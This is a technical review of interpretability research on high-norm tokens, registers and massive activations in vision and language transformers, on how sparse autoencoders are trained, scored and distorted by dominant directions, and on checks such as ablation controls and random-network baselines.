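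The position of a bright spot in an attention map is weak evidence about the patch underneath. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) took two crops of each image, one shifted by a single patch, so that most patches appeared in both crops with identical pixels. In a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions, they measured how far the attention would have to move to turn one crop's map into the other's. The average was 5.4 patch widths for attention to long patches and 2.5 for attention to the rest. The comparison is a little unfair because concentrated attention has further to move than attention spread over many patches. But two random points on the shared 13-by-13 grid are about 6.8 patch widths apart on average, so the long patches moved nearly as far as they would by chance.

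Bright spots in attention maps don't always seem to coincide with large norms. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) reports a dominant bright spot in an attention map of DINOv2-L with no matching large norm at the output. However, the paper measures norms after the last block, while the attention map comes from inside it. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) reports that the largest norms in DINOv2-L drop in the last layer, so the patch's norm may still have been large when the class token attended to it.

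Darcet and colleagues found high-norm patch tokens only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, but factors other than size matter too. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that OpenCLIP-B had about as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H, or more.

### Registers, with and without retraining

Darcet and colleagues proposed adding extra tokens, called registers, to perform whatever function the high-norm patches serve. Registers have learned starting values and take part in every layer like other tokens, but the model discards them after the last layer. When they retrained three kinds of model with four registers each, the high-norm patches disappeared from the output.

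The effect on performance depended on the task. For DINOv2, a standard segmentation score rose from 46.6 to 47.9, while the share of objects that a label-free method located correctly rose from 35.3% to 55.4% on one test set. For OpenCLIP, that share fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. Darcet and colleagues suggest that OpenCLIP's value vectors already leave out the large values, so the method had less room to improve.

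Jiang and colleagues obtained most of this benefit without retraining. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, they found that fewer than ten feed-forward units in layer 6, which they call register neurons, were consistently very active at the long patches. To move the long hidden state out of the image, they added one extra token that started at zero, copied each register neuron's highest activation to that token, and set that neuron's activations at all other tokens to zero. The extra token then became long instead of the patches. Copying equally high activations into randomly chosen units had no such effect, so the output weights of the register neurons matter as well as their activations.

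With this extra token, DINOv2-L located 53.8% of objects correctly, compared with 32.2% without it and 56.2% for a version trained with registers. OpenCLIP's result again hardly changed.

The same technique suggests that the model loses what a patch shows when the patch's hidden state becomes long. CLIP can misidentify an object if someone writes another object's name on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved the long hidden states onto the patches containing the writing, the success rate of this attack fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they blanked out the text in the image.

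### Global information or a fixed bias?

Darcet and colleagues think the model reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image. They trained linear classifiers on one token per image from the largest DINOv2 model.

| Token used | ImageNet | Aircraft types | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 86.0% | 87.3% | 91.5% |
| Ordinary patch | 65.8% | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Long patch | 69.0% | 79.1% | 85.2% |

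A high-norm patch is far more informative than an ordinary one about the type of aircraft or car in the image, although the difference on ImageNet is small. But it is less informative about its own position, which a linear classifier identified correctly 22.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for ordinary patches.

Sun, Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion after studying DINOv2 models trained with registers. They replaced every register at every layer with its average over 10,000 images, which removes any information specific to one image. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four models of different sizes. On this evidence, a register supplies a constant, much as the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B do.

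Jiang and colleagues have evidence for both views. A classifier trained on their added token in DINOv2-L reached 84.5% on ImageNet, against 73.3% for a patch in the centre of the image, so the token contains global information. But in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6% when they set the register neurons to zero everywhere, and returned to 71.3% when they then gave each attention head one fixed key and one fixed value, averaged over 1,000 images.

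Both findings can be true because a classifier can read information from a token even if the model doesn't use that information. The evidence that these models need only the constant to classify images is strong, since two different interventions removed the image-specific part without a noticeable loss. Neither experiment tested tasks such as segmentation, where the image-specific part might matter more. Models can also learn to use registers for content if their design encourages it. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model whose registers exchange information between several images, and reports that they are useful for later tasks.

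### How a sparse autoencoder is trained and scored

An SAE rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Let x be a hidden state with d channels. A common version, TopK, computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W(x-b)+c)\big), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

Each row of W produces a score for how well one latent matches x. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up the corresponding directions d, each of length 1. Training adjusts all these weights to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², while the network that produced x stays fixed. Researchers hope each latent will correspond to something recognisable, such as text about the weather.

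Researchers usually score an SAE by the share of the hidden states' variance it explains. To find out which latents affect the model's predictions, they replace the hidden state with its reconstruction, set one latent to zero, and measure how much worse the predictions become. They have to compare the result with predictions from the complete reconstruction, because the SAE's errors already make predictions somewhat worse before any latent is removed.

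In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on the registers and high-norm patches of small DINOv2 models. They conclude that registers represent high-level concepts, while high-norm patches mostly represent texture and background. Removing the five most active latents lowered the similarity between the altered and original hidden states by 48.2% for registers and 0.3% for high-norm patches. But removing the five least active register latents lowered it by 47.1%, so the choice of latents hardly mattered. Varma and colleagues attribute this to registers failing as a group once the disturbance is large enough. A simpler possibility is that most of the drop came from replacing the registers with their SAE reconstruction, which had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals.

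Another weakness of their comparison is that they defined long patches as the top 2.37% by norm, which selects the same number of patches whether or not any stand out. Darcet and colleagues found no outliers at the output of DINOv2 models this small.

### A score of 99.96% with a third missing

Variance explained is a poor score when one direction holds nearly all the variance, as it does in the middle layers of many language models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the problem in ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the middle layer of each model, using 5 million tokens of encyclopedia text. The SAEs had four times as many latents as channels and 64 active latents per token.

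They split the variance into the part along the first principal component, which is the direction with the most variance, and everything at right angles to it, which they call content. If the first component has a share w of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained U is

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{content}}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component accounts for 99.888% of the variance, so only 0.112% is content. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the first component almost perfectly but leaves 33% of the content variance unexplained. That is only about 0.037% of the total variance (0.112% × 33%), so the SAE's explained-variance score is 99.96%. An SAE that reconstructed the first component perfectly and everything else as a constant would still score 99.89%.

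| Model | Variance in first component | Variance explained | Content unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAE is the best in the table by the usual score but the worst when judged by content. The Gemma-2-9B SAE is the worst by the usual score.

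The size of the problem in published SAEs depends largely on preprocessing. Delisle and Tan calculated the ratio of unexplained content to total unexplained variance, which is 1 if the usual score is accurate. The median was 98.8 for Qwen Scope on unfiltered text, but it fell to about 1.03 when they left out the 0.8% of hidden states with extreme norms, as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training. The medians for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs were between 1.02 and 1.05. OpenAI's SAEs normalise each hidden state first, and one of them had a ratio of 10.9 when measured on the original hidden states.

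The same distortion occurs in image models. In a middle layer of DINOv2-base, the first principal component accounted for 96.2% of the variance between patches. An SAE left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34.3% of the content. With registers, either trained or added afterwards, the first component's share fell to about 4%, and the gap between the two unexplained fractions nearly disappeared.

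### Important latents that change from run to run

Two SAEs trained on the same hidden states but from different random starting weights don't learn the same latents. Delisle and Tan count a latent as shared if its cosine similarity to some direction in the other SAE is at least 0.7. In models with a dominant direction, the latents that matter most to the model were the hardest to find again, although they should be the easiest. The last column gives the result when they removed the first component before training.

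| Model | All latents shared | Top 50 shared | Top 50 shared, first component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

To see where the unstable latents come from, suppose the first component is the horizontal direction and an SAE has to reconstruct the vector (6, 0). It can use one latent with direction (1, 0) and an activation of 6, or two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 5, because their vertical parts cancel. Both reconstructions are exact, and TopK doesn't penalize the extra latent as long as the number of active latents stays within its limit. In a space with thousands of channels, there are many ways to choose the parts that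 cancel, so each run ends up with different ones.

These latents also look more important than they are. Setting one of the pair to zero changes the reconstruction to (3, 4) or (3, −4), which halves the first component and adds a large vertical part. To find out which change does the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent at right angles to the first component. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent, so most of the apparent importance came from breaking the cancellation.

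A penalty on activation size should favour the solution with one latent, which has a total activation of 6, over the solution with two, which has a total of 10. Adding this penalty to the GPT-2 SAE raised agreement between runs on the top 50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. But 73% of the top 50 were still partly aligned with the first component. These latents had mostly become more reproducible instead of being replaced by ones that represent content. Two runs can therefore agree on a latent that has little to do with the meaning of the text.

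### Removing the first component

Delisle and Tan's main remedy, bypass, subtracts each hidden state's first component before the hidden state enters the SAE, then adds that component back to the reconstruction. The language model still receives the large values it needs, but the SAE no longer has to represent them. On tokens with very long hidden states in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the ordinary SAE's 64 active latents had directions at least slightly aligned with the first component.

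Bypass reduced the unexplained content by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but only by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. Even in Qwen, about two-thirds of the reduction came from the 1.9% of tokens whose hidden states had the largest norms. On the remaining 98%, the squared error fell by about 15%. Qwen probably gained the most on ordinary tokens because its SAE was using about 27 latents per ordinary token for directions aligned with the first component, compared with about three in GPT-2.

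Replacing Qwen's hidden states with the reconstruction also raised the model's loss less with bypass, by 0.065 instead of 0.115, a reduction of 44%. In the other models, the reduction was between 0.6% and 10.6%. Bypass has a small advantage in these comparisons because it stores the first component as an extra number, but it kept most of its gain in reconstruction when Delisle and Tan allowed it one fewer latent to compensate.

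The large gains in agreement apply only to the top of the ranking. Across all latents, agreement in GPT-2 was slightly lower with bypass (44.3%) than without it (46.6%), and agreement never exceeded 68% in any model. The gains can also depend on how researchers measure importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's nonzero activations with other nonzero values of the same latent, instead of with zero, bypass raised agreement on the top 50 only from 83% to 85% in GPT-2, but from 27.5% to 95.5% in Pythia-1.4B. As with massive activations, setting a value to zero can do damage that a more typical replacement does not.

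Leaving latents aligned with the first component out of the ranking achieves most of the improvement in agreement without retraining an existing SAE. Excluding those whose squared cosine with that direction was at least 0.01 removed less than 4% of the latents and raised agreement on the top 50 to between 77.5% and 96%.

An even simpler remedy is to drop the first token of every text. Sun, Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that several models have massive activations only at that position. In Llama-3.1-8B, dropping it lowers the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7% without the first token, so other positions must have extreme values too. Researchers who rely on the 2024 pattern therefore need to check that it holds in their own model.

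Better rankings can help find more useful latents. Delisle and Tan tested whether changing five latents from the top 50 could switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" to suit a different subject. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With aligned latents excluded, it worked 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of the time. In Gemma-2-2B, where the original ranking was already stable, the success rate was about 65% with either ranking. In another test, where simple classifiers used 20 latents each, Bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

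### Latents that respond to length

Other differences in norm still affect an SAE after you remove one direction. A latent's score is essentially the dot product of its weights w with the token's activation x, which equals ‖w‖‖x‖cos(x, w). Suppose w has norm 1. A token with norm 10 and a cosine of 0.9 to w scores 9, while a token with norm 1,000 and a cosine of 0.05 scores 50, so the second activates the latent more strongly even though it is nearly orthogonal to w.

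Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this is the wrong score for a transformer, because each block normalises the hidden state before reading it. In their tests, exchanging the directions of two random tokens' hidden states changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as exchanging their lengths. They replace the score with

$$s = e^{\beta}\,\lVert x\rVert^{a}\cos(x, w) + c$$

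where the SAE learns the exponent a and the overall scale β during training. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary score up to a constant factor, and an exponent of 0 ignores length entirely. In Qwen3-8B, a single exponent for all latents settled at about 0.26. With that value, the two tokens above score about 1.64 and 0.30 (taking the scale as 1 and leaving out c), so the better-aligned token wins. When each latent had its own exponent, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

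Naihin and Stambler found that the latents of an ordinary SAE with no close match in the cosine-scored one fired 22 times as often on the longest quarter of tokens as on the shortest quarter. For the cosine-scored SAE's unmatched latents, the ratio was only 4.7. This is good evidence that length affects which latents an SAE learns. Some of the ordinary SAE's unmatched latents may still represent content, since long tokens may also have some content in common, as punctuation marks do.

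The cosine-scored SAE was also better at isolating concepts. On eight classification tasks, its single best latent for each task averaged 81.3% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for the ordinary SAE. Both SAEs explained about 77% of the variance. The advantage shrank to 9.4 percentage points with five latents, which may help explain why Delisle and Tan saw almost no difference with 20 latents. The ordinary SAE did better on sentiment by 3.5 points, so length may carry useful information for that task. Naihin and Stambler also mention deep layers of models with LayerNorm as an exception.

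A language model's descriptions of the latents showed no such improvement. In each SAE, they correctly predicted when a latent would fire for about 20% of latents. The cosine score thus seems to help an SAE learn particular concepts without making its typical latent easier to interpret.

One of the paper's supporting results is hard to reconcile with the rest. On the longest quarter of tokens, the ordinary SAE's variance explained was −184, where 1 is perfect, so its squared error was 185 times the variance of those tokens. The overall score could then be 77% only if the total variance were about 200 times the variance within that quarter. Perhaps the two figures average over tokens differently.

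### Dead latents and their revival

An SAE can also waste latents by never using them. In a TopK SAE, a latent contributes to the reconstruction only if its score is among the k highest. A latent that never reaches the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, much like a dead ReLU unit. Its input hidden states don't change during training, so it can recover mainly if competing latents change enough to let it back into the top k. In variants such as BatchTopK, latents compete across all the tokens in a batch, so high scores on tokens with large-norm hidden states can crowd out latents that respond to tokens with smaller norms.

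Counts of dead latents depend on the definition. Ro and colleagues mark a latent as dead during training if it has not fired for a set number of steps. Delisle and Tan instead count a latent as alive only if it fires on more than about 0.094% of a sample of 106,496 tokens. By that rule, a latent that fires once in 2,000 tokens isn't alive, although it fires about 50 times in the sample. (By the 3/N bound, a latent that never fired would have a rate below about 0.003%.)

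A fixed cut-off also makes large SAEs look worse. With 64 active latents per token, the average latent fires on 2.1% of tokens in the GPT-2 SAE, which has 3,072 latents, but on only 0.45% in the Qwen SAE, which has 14,336. By this rule, 2,962 latents (96%) were alive in the GPT-2 SAE, compared with 5,098 (36%) in the Qwen SAE. The share of dead latents can also rise while the number of live ones grows. When Naihin and Stambler tripled the size of an ordinary SAE, the dead share rose from 77.4% to 89.4%, but the number of live latents grew by about 40%.

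There are two common ways to bring dead latents back. Resampling gives a dead latent new weights that point towards inputs the SAE reconstructs badly, a more targeted version of how ReDo resets dormant units. The other method adds an auxiliary loss, which Ro and colleagues write as

$$L = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2, \qquad e = x-\hat x$$

Here e is the error left by the live latents' reconstruction, and ê approximates e using only the highest-scoring dead latents. The constant α weights the second term, which gives the dead latents gradients even though they play no part in the first. They may eventually become strong enough to compete with the live ones.

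Both methods push a revived latent towards whatever the SAE still gets wrong. If the SAE has missed a rare concept, the latent may learn it. But the largest errors can come from a few extreme tokens. In Delisle and Tan's ordinary SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B, the 1.9% of tokens with the longest activation vectors accounted for about a quarter of the squared error in content. Revived latents in an SAE like this could easily specialise in those tokens. Delisle and Tan trained their SAEs without an auxiliary loss, so their results don't show whether this happens.

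An SAE with no dead latents can still have a poor set of latents. In Naihin and Stambler's main comparison, which used an auxiliary loss, neither the ordinary nor the cosine-scored SAE had any dead latents at the end. Yet the ordinary one was much worse at isolating concepts and had many latents that fired mainly on long tokens. Researchers have to test a revived latent like any other to find out whether it means anything. They can check whether a description of it predicts when it fires on new text, whether it appears in other runs, whether changing it has the expected effect on the model, and whether a network with random weights yields similar latents.

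Removing the source of the crowding may work better than reviving latents one by one. With bypass and no auxiliary loss, the number of live latents in the Qwen SAE rose from 5,098 to 7,638, and the share of live latents that reappeared in another run rose from 47.8% to 61.4%.

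## How can an artifact be told from meaningful structure before it is interpreted?

Any striking pattern in a network, including a revived SAE latent, needs testing before anyone interprets it. For example, Wang found that one direction held 99.5% of the variance of the hidden states in a middle layer of the language model Qwen3-0.6B, and that normalising the token vectors lowered this share to 5.8%. Such a direction could represent something important about the text, supply a constant that later layers need, or have no effect at all.

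Seven checks can narrow down the possibilities. It makes sense to start with those that need only recorded hidden states, then move to those that change the running model, and end with comparisons with other networks, which may require new training runs. The table shows hypothetical results that would support each interpretation.

| Check | Inert | Constant but necessary | Content-bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
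| Locate by token, channel and layer | Any location | Two channels at first tokens | Many tokens |
| Vary the inputs | Any pattern | Value at first tokens varies by 1% | Value changes with the subject of the text |
| Exclude first tokens or normalise rows | Any change | Share falls to 4% | Share stays high |
| Replace with zero, mean and resampled values | Loss never rises | Loss rises only with zero | Loss rises with all three |
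| Make changes of equal size elsewhere | Nothing to explain | Zeroing does more harm than the control | Using the mean does more harm than the control |
| Repeat with other training seeds | No effect in any run | Same constant, perhaps in other channels | Same information, perhaps in other channels |
| Compare with random networks | Any share | Share is much lower | Information is harder to read |

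Only the replacement experiment can show that the direction is inert, because a pattern with no effect can't be identified by where it appears or what values it takes. The other checks rule out specific mistakes.

### Which tokens, channels and layers?

Let v be the direction, scaled to length 1, x_t the hidden state of token t, and x̄ the average hidden state. The contributions of each token and each channel are

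$$\text{token } t:\ \frac{\big(v\cdot(x_t-\bar x)\big)^2}{\sum_s \big(v\cdot(x_s-\bar x)\big)^2}, \qquad \text{channel } c:\ v_c^2$$

and each set adds up to 1. Suppose the sample has 200 texts of 128 tokens, and the component along v is about 2,000 at every first token and about 0 elsewhere. First tokens are then only 0.8% of the sample but contribute 99.2% of the variance along v. The other tokens contribute the rest, because the large values pull the average away from zero. Suppose also that two channels contribute 0.74 and 0.25. The direction then comes from massive activations, and the analyst can rule out that it mainly reflects differences between ordinary tokens. If all tokens had contributed about equally, an outlier dimension would be more likely.

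An analyst can't assume that a pattern found in one model will appear at the same depth in another. Chen, Tian and colleagues surveyed open models and found no typical depth for the largest activation, even within one family. In Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, the values jump early and stay high, while in Qwen3.5 and Gemma they build up gradually. To check that the maxima did not depend on a few odd texts, the researchers repeated the measurement for four models on five subsets of 1,000 texts. The standard deviation of the maximum was never more than 10.1% of its average.

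Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component accounted for 93–94% of the variance in layers 3 and 12 of Pythia-1.4B but only 11% in the last layer. A dominant direction in one layer is therefore weak evidence about the other layers.

### Varying the inputs

Suppose the component along v at the first token averages 2,000 over many texts, with a standard deviation of 20. Differences between texts then account for about (20/2,000)², or 0.01%, of the variance along v. Nearly all the variance comes from the difference between first tokens and other tokens, so the component shows whether a token comes first and almost nothing about the text's content.

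Real massive activations can be nearly constant across inputs. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the largest activation in LLaMA2-13B had a standard deviation across 100 texts of 1.1% of its mean. By comparison, the activation ranked at the top 1% by magnitude in the same model averaged 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

This check is uninformative if every text begins with the same special token, because that token's hidden state never changes. The analyst has to vary the first token. Even then, its hidden state can only reflect which token came first, because later words can't affect it. A massive activation at a later full stop could also reflect the text before it.

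Removing the start-of-text token is also informative, but it affects more than the massive activations. Owen and colleagues found that it eliminated these activations in some Gemma models and made them much smaller in Gemma 3, but it also worsened perplexity in every Gemma model they tested.

### Recomputing without the long vectors

The next check is to drop the first tokens' rows from the recorded matrix and recompute the variance. This is safer than removing the tokens from the input because it leaves the other hidden states unchanged. Normalising all rows to the same length is a useful variant because it also deals with long vectors at positions the analyst has not noticed.

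If the leading share falls from 99.5% to 4%, the layer as a whole has not collapsed. If it stays high, there are probably more long vectors elsewhere. Excluding the first position was enough in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen-2.5-7B. If the share stays high after both exclusion and normalisation, that would suggest an outlier dimension or a real loss of variety among ordinary tokens.

The choice of summary statistic can also change a conclusion. Chakraborty and colleagues compared eight models by the highest effective rank each reached as the amount of context varied. Using the average or median instead left the order of the models largely the same, but using the lowest effective rank reversed it. It is therefore best to choose the statistic before seeing the results, or to report several.

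None of these calculations can establish whether the model uses the direction.

### Replacing the direction with zero, a mean or another text's value

To find out, the analyst changes the component at the first token and lets the later layers run as usual. Zero ablation sets the component to 0, mean ablation uses its average over other texts, and resample ablation uses its value from another randomly chosen text. All three remove any information about the current text.

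The mean has to come from first tokens only. Averaged over all tokens, the component in this example would be about 16, and replacing 2,000 with 16 is almost the same as replacing it with zero. Random draws from all tokens have the same problem, since 127 out of 128 would be near zero. The choice of replacement values also greatly affected Delisle and Tan's ranking of SAE latents in GPT-2. When they replaced a latent's activations with draws from its whole distribution, zeros included, two training runs agreed on only 4.0% of the 50 most important latents. When they used only nonzero draws, and only where the latent fired, the runs agreed on 83%.

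A simple model shows why the replacement matters. Let a component have mean μ and standard deviation σ over different texts, and let the damage be the average squared difference between the original value and its replacement. Then

$$\text{zero: } \mu^2+\sigma^2, \qquad \text{mean: } \sigma^2, \qquad \text{resample: } 2\sigma^2$$

Replacing the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B with zero would do about 330 times as much damage as replacing it with its mean, although both remove the same information. Resampling does twice as much damage as using the mean because it inserts details from the wrong text.

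*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for most components. It originally used zero ablation to find which parts of a model a task depends on, and repeated its main experiments with mean ablation for this reason. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains how zero ablation can make an irrelevant component look important. All components write to the same residual stream, so zeroing one can give later components inputs unlike any they received in training. If those later components matter for the task, performance falls even though the zeroed component was irrelevant. In the paper's experiments, reducing a model to the parts needed for one task required keeping more components with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

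*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of damage from ablation: "deletion", the loss of information about the input, and "spoofing", the harm done by a replacement that passes misleading information to later layers. The method replaces a component's output with the constant that raises the loss least. No constant contains information about the input, so any extra damage from another replacement must be spoofing. The paper tests this on GPT-2 with sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives an object. For the median attention head or feed-forward block, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Nearly nine-tenths of such a component's apparent importance under zero ablation therefore came from the inserted value.

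Zero ablation is still needed here, however, to test whether the model depends on a massive activation's constant value. The best constant would presumably be close to the activation's mean, so substituting it would do almost no damage whether or not the model depends on that value.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5, and replacing its activation along one direction with zero raises the loss to 7.3, but replacing it with its mean or with resampled values leaves the loss at 2.5. The model then needs that activation, but only as a constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in LLaMA2. Zeroing also shrinks RMSNorm's divisor, so showing that later layers need the constant itself requires repeating the test with the divisor held at its original value. If replacing the activation with its mean raised the loss to 2.9, the direction would also carry information that varies with the input.

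If the loss stayed at 2.5 with all three replacements, the direction would be inert for this text and this measure of performance. But a component can seem inert when removed alone if others serve the same function. In an intermediate checkpoint of Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues removed the three largest channels of the sink token one at a time, and average attention to the first token fell by only 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three together lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. An analyst should therefore remove the whole direction, not just its largest channel.

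### Controls of equal magnitude

Zeroing a value of 2,000 changes a hidden state far more than zeroing a value of 0.2. Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed values near the median as their control, so the control matched the number of values changed but not the size of the change. The result shows that zeroing four values doesn't always harm the model, but not that an equally large change elsewhere would be harmless.

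In October 2026, McClendon and colleagues published an example in which matching for size overturned the first interpretation. They tested whether training regulates the massive activation in their 51-million-parameter model. Starting from a checkpoint where the activation was declining, they doubled the weights that write to its channel and resumed training. The activation shrank back towards its previous size. When they set the weights to zero instead, training restored the activation. Both responses were stronger than those of a random channel whose writing weights had about the same overall length, and neither depended on weight decay. These results suggested at first that training had a special mechanism for the massive activation.

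But channels with equally large weights can have very different activations, and the random channel's activation was small. McClendon and colleagues therefore compared two changes that raised the root mean square of the whole hidden state by the same amount, to within 3%. They either doubled the massive activation alone or scaled up the 16 largest channels by a common factor. Scaling the 16 channels nearly preserved the hidden state's direction, while doubling the massive activation distorted it 11 times as much. They trained both versions for 300 steps.

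| Change | Excess removed by training |
|---|---|
| Massive activation doubled | 73% |
| 16 largest channels enlarged together | 71% |
| Small random channel doubled | about 20% |

The pullback seems to depend on the overall size of the hidden state, not on which channel is large or how far its direction has turned. The control is good but not fully independent, because the 16 largest channels presumably include the massive activation. Doubling only the second-largest channel would be a useful additional control. The figure for the small channel seems to describe that channel's own size, whereas the other two figures describe the whole hidden state.

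The normalisation gain of the massive activation's channel was also ordinary for a large channel. It was 0.69, and the eight largest channels all had gains between about 0.65 and 0.84. Compared only with the typical gain of 1.25, the low value had looked as if the model were suppressing that channel.

McClendon and colleagues also describe how to match channels when no two have the same magnitude. They fit the relationship between magnitude and the property of interest on much smaller channels, then check whether the largest ones depart from it. Including the next-largest channels in the fit can distort the curve and make the largest channel look exceptional when it isn't. They require at least ten channels per group, because clear differences in smaller samples had twice vanished when they collected more data.

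These results apply only to models without a clear gap between the large channels and the rest. The 51-million-parameter model has no such gap, so its massive activation can be compared with channels of similar size. In the fully trained Pythia-410m, the gap is so wide that no smaller channel is a close enough match, and McClendon and colleagues don't claim that their conclusion holds there. The hypothetical model, in which two channels account for 99% of the direction, probably has the same problem.

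A possible test is to keep the length of the first token's activation vector but move its large component to a different direction. If the model still worked, that would show that only the length matters, whereas a failure would show that later layers depend on the original direction. This test is hypothetical, but Delisle and Tan used a simpler control of this kind in an image model. Removing the first principal component before training a sparse autoencoder lowered the unexplained content from 34.3% to 33.3%, while removing a random direction gave 34.4%. The small gain therefore depended on which direction was removed. However, a random direction holds far less variance, so this control doesn't match the magnitude of what was removed.

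### Repeating the analysis across training seeds

A channel number that appears in every text may still be an accident of one training run. McClendon and colleagues compared the channels that dominate the sink token in models with the same architecture and data but different random seeds.

| Model | Seed | Three largest channels |
|---|---|---|
| 51 million parameters | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51 million parameters | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |
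| Pythia-410m | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410m | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410m | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

No channel is common to all three Pythia models, so looking for a meaning in channel 357 itself would be a mistake. The two small models do share channel 399. This would happen less than 2% of the time if three of the 512 channels were picked at random, but a single coincidence is little evidence of a pattern. The layer where the values appear, the position of the sink and the number of large channels also varied with the seed.

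The analyst should compare the direction's role across seeds. If every seed produces a direction that is large at first tokens, is nearly constant, and harms the model when zeroed, that direction is a reproducible result of training, even if different channels hold it in each model. If only one seed produces such a direction, it may still be necessary in that model, but an explanation of it won't apply to the others.

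The training runs being compared also have to be independent. In Pythia-410m, the three channels that were largest at the end of training were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000, so later checkpoints of one run would agree even if the choice of channels were arbitrary. Comparisons between fine-tuned models have the same limitation. Rudman and colleagues found that GPT-2's three main outlier dimensions stayed the same after fine-tuning, but every run started from the same pretrained weights.

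Retraining an SAE with a different seed tests whether its latents are reproducible, but not whether the underlying model is. Requiring the same individual latents to recur can also be too strict. Delisle and Tan cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which many latents failed to recur, but the subspaces they span largely did. Two SAEs can therefore capture the same information but divide it among different latents.

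### Random networks as a baseline

Some patterns come from the architecture or the text and would appear without any training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this is true of interpretable SAE latents. The study trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and some of these kept the trained embeddings.

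To score 100 latents from each SAE, a language model described each latent from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the latent fired on marked tokens in other examples. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in small models such as Pythia-70M.

As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. This helps explain the high scores in random networks. Every occurrence of "weather" normally starts from the same vector, and a random network preserves enough of it for a latent to fire mainly on that word. The description "fires on the word weather" is then accurate, even though the random network has learned nothing about weather.

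A high interpretability score therefore shows that a description predicts when a latent fires. It doesn't show that training created the latent or that the model uses it. Heap and colleagues found a partial way to separate the networks by measuring how a latent's activation is spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w$$

where p_w is the share of the activation that falls on token w. A latent that fires on only one token scores 0, and one that fires equally on eight scores 3. In the trained models, this entropy rose in later layers, as it should if latents there respond to broader ideas. In the random ones, it generally stayed lower. High entropy alone isn't evidence of an abstract concept, however, because the control with fresh random vectors had high entropy too.

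Random baselines don't always match trained models. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that language may be unusual because individual words are already sparse, meaningful units.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The analyst applies the same method to B randomised networks and counts how many give a result at least as strong as the original:

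$$p = \frac{1+\text{number at least as strong}}{B+1}$$

If the dominant direction accounted for 99.5% of the variance in the trained model and at most 3% in any of 19 random networks, p would be 1/20, or 0.05. With 99 such networks, it would be 0.01. The analyst could then rule out architecture and text alone as the cause. The direction could still be a constant or represent content, since training can produce either.

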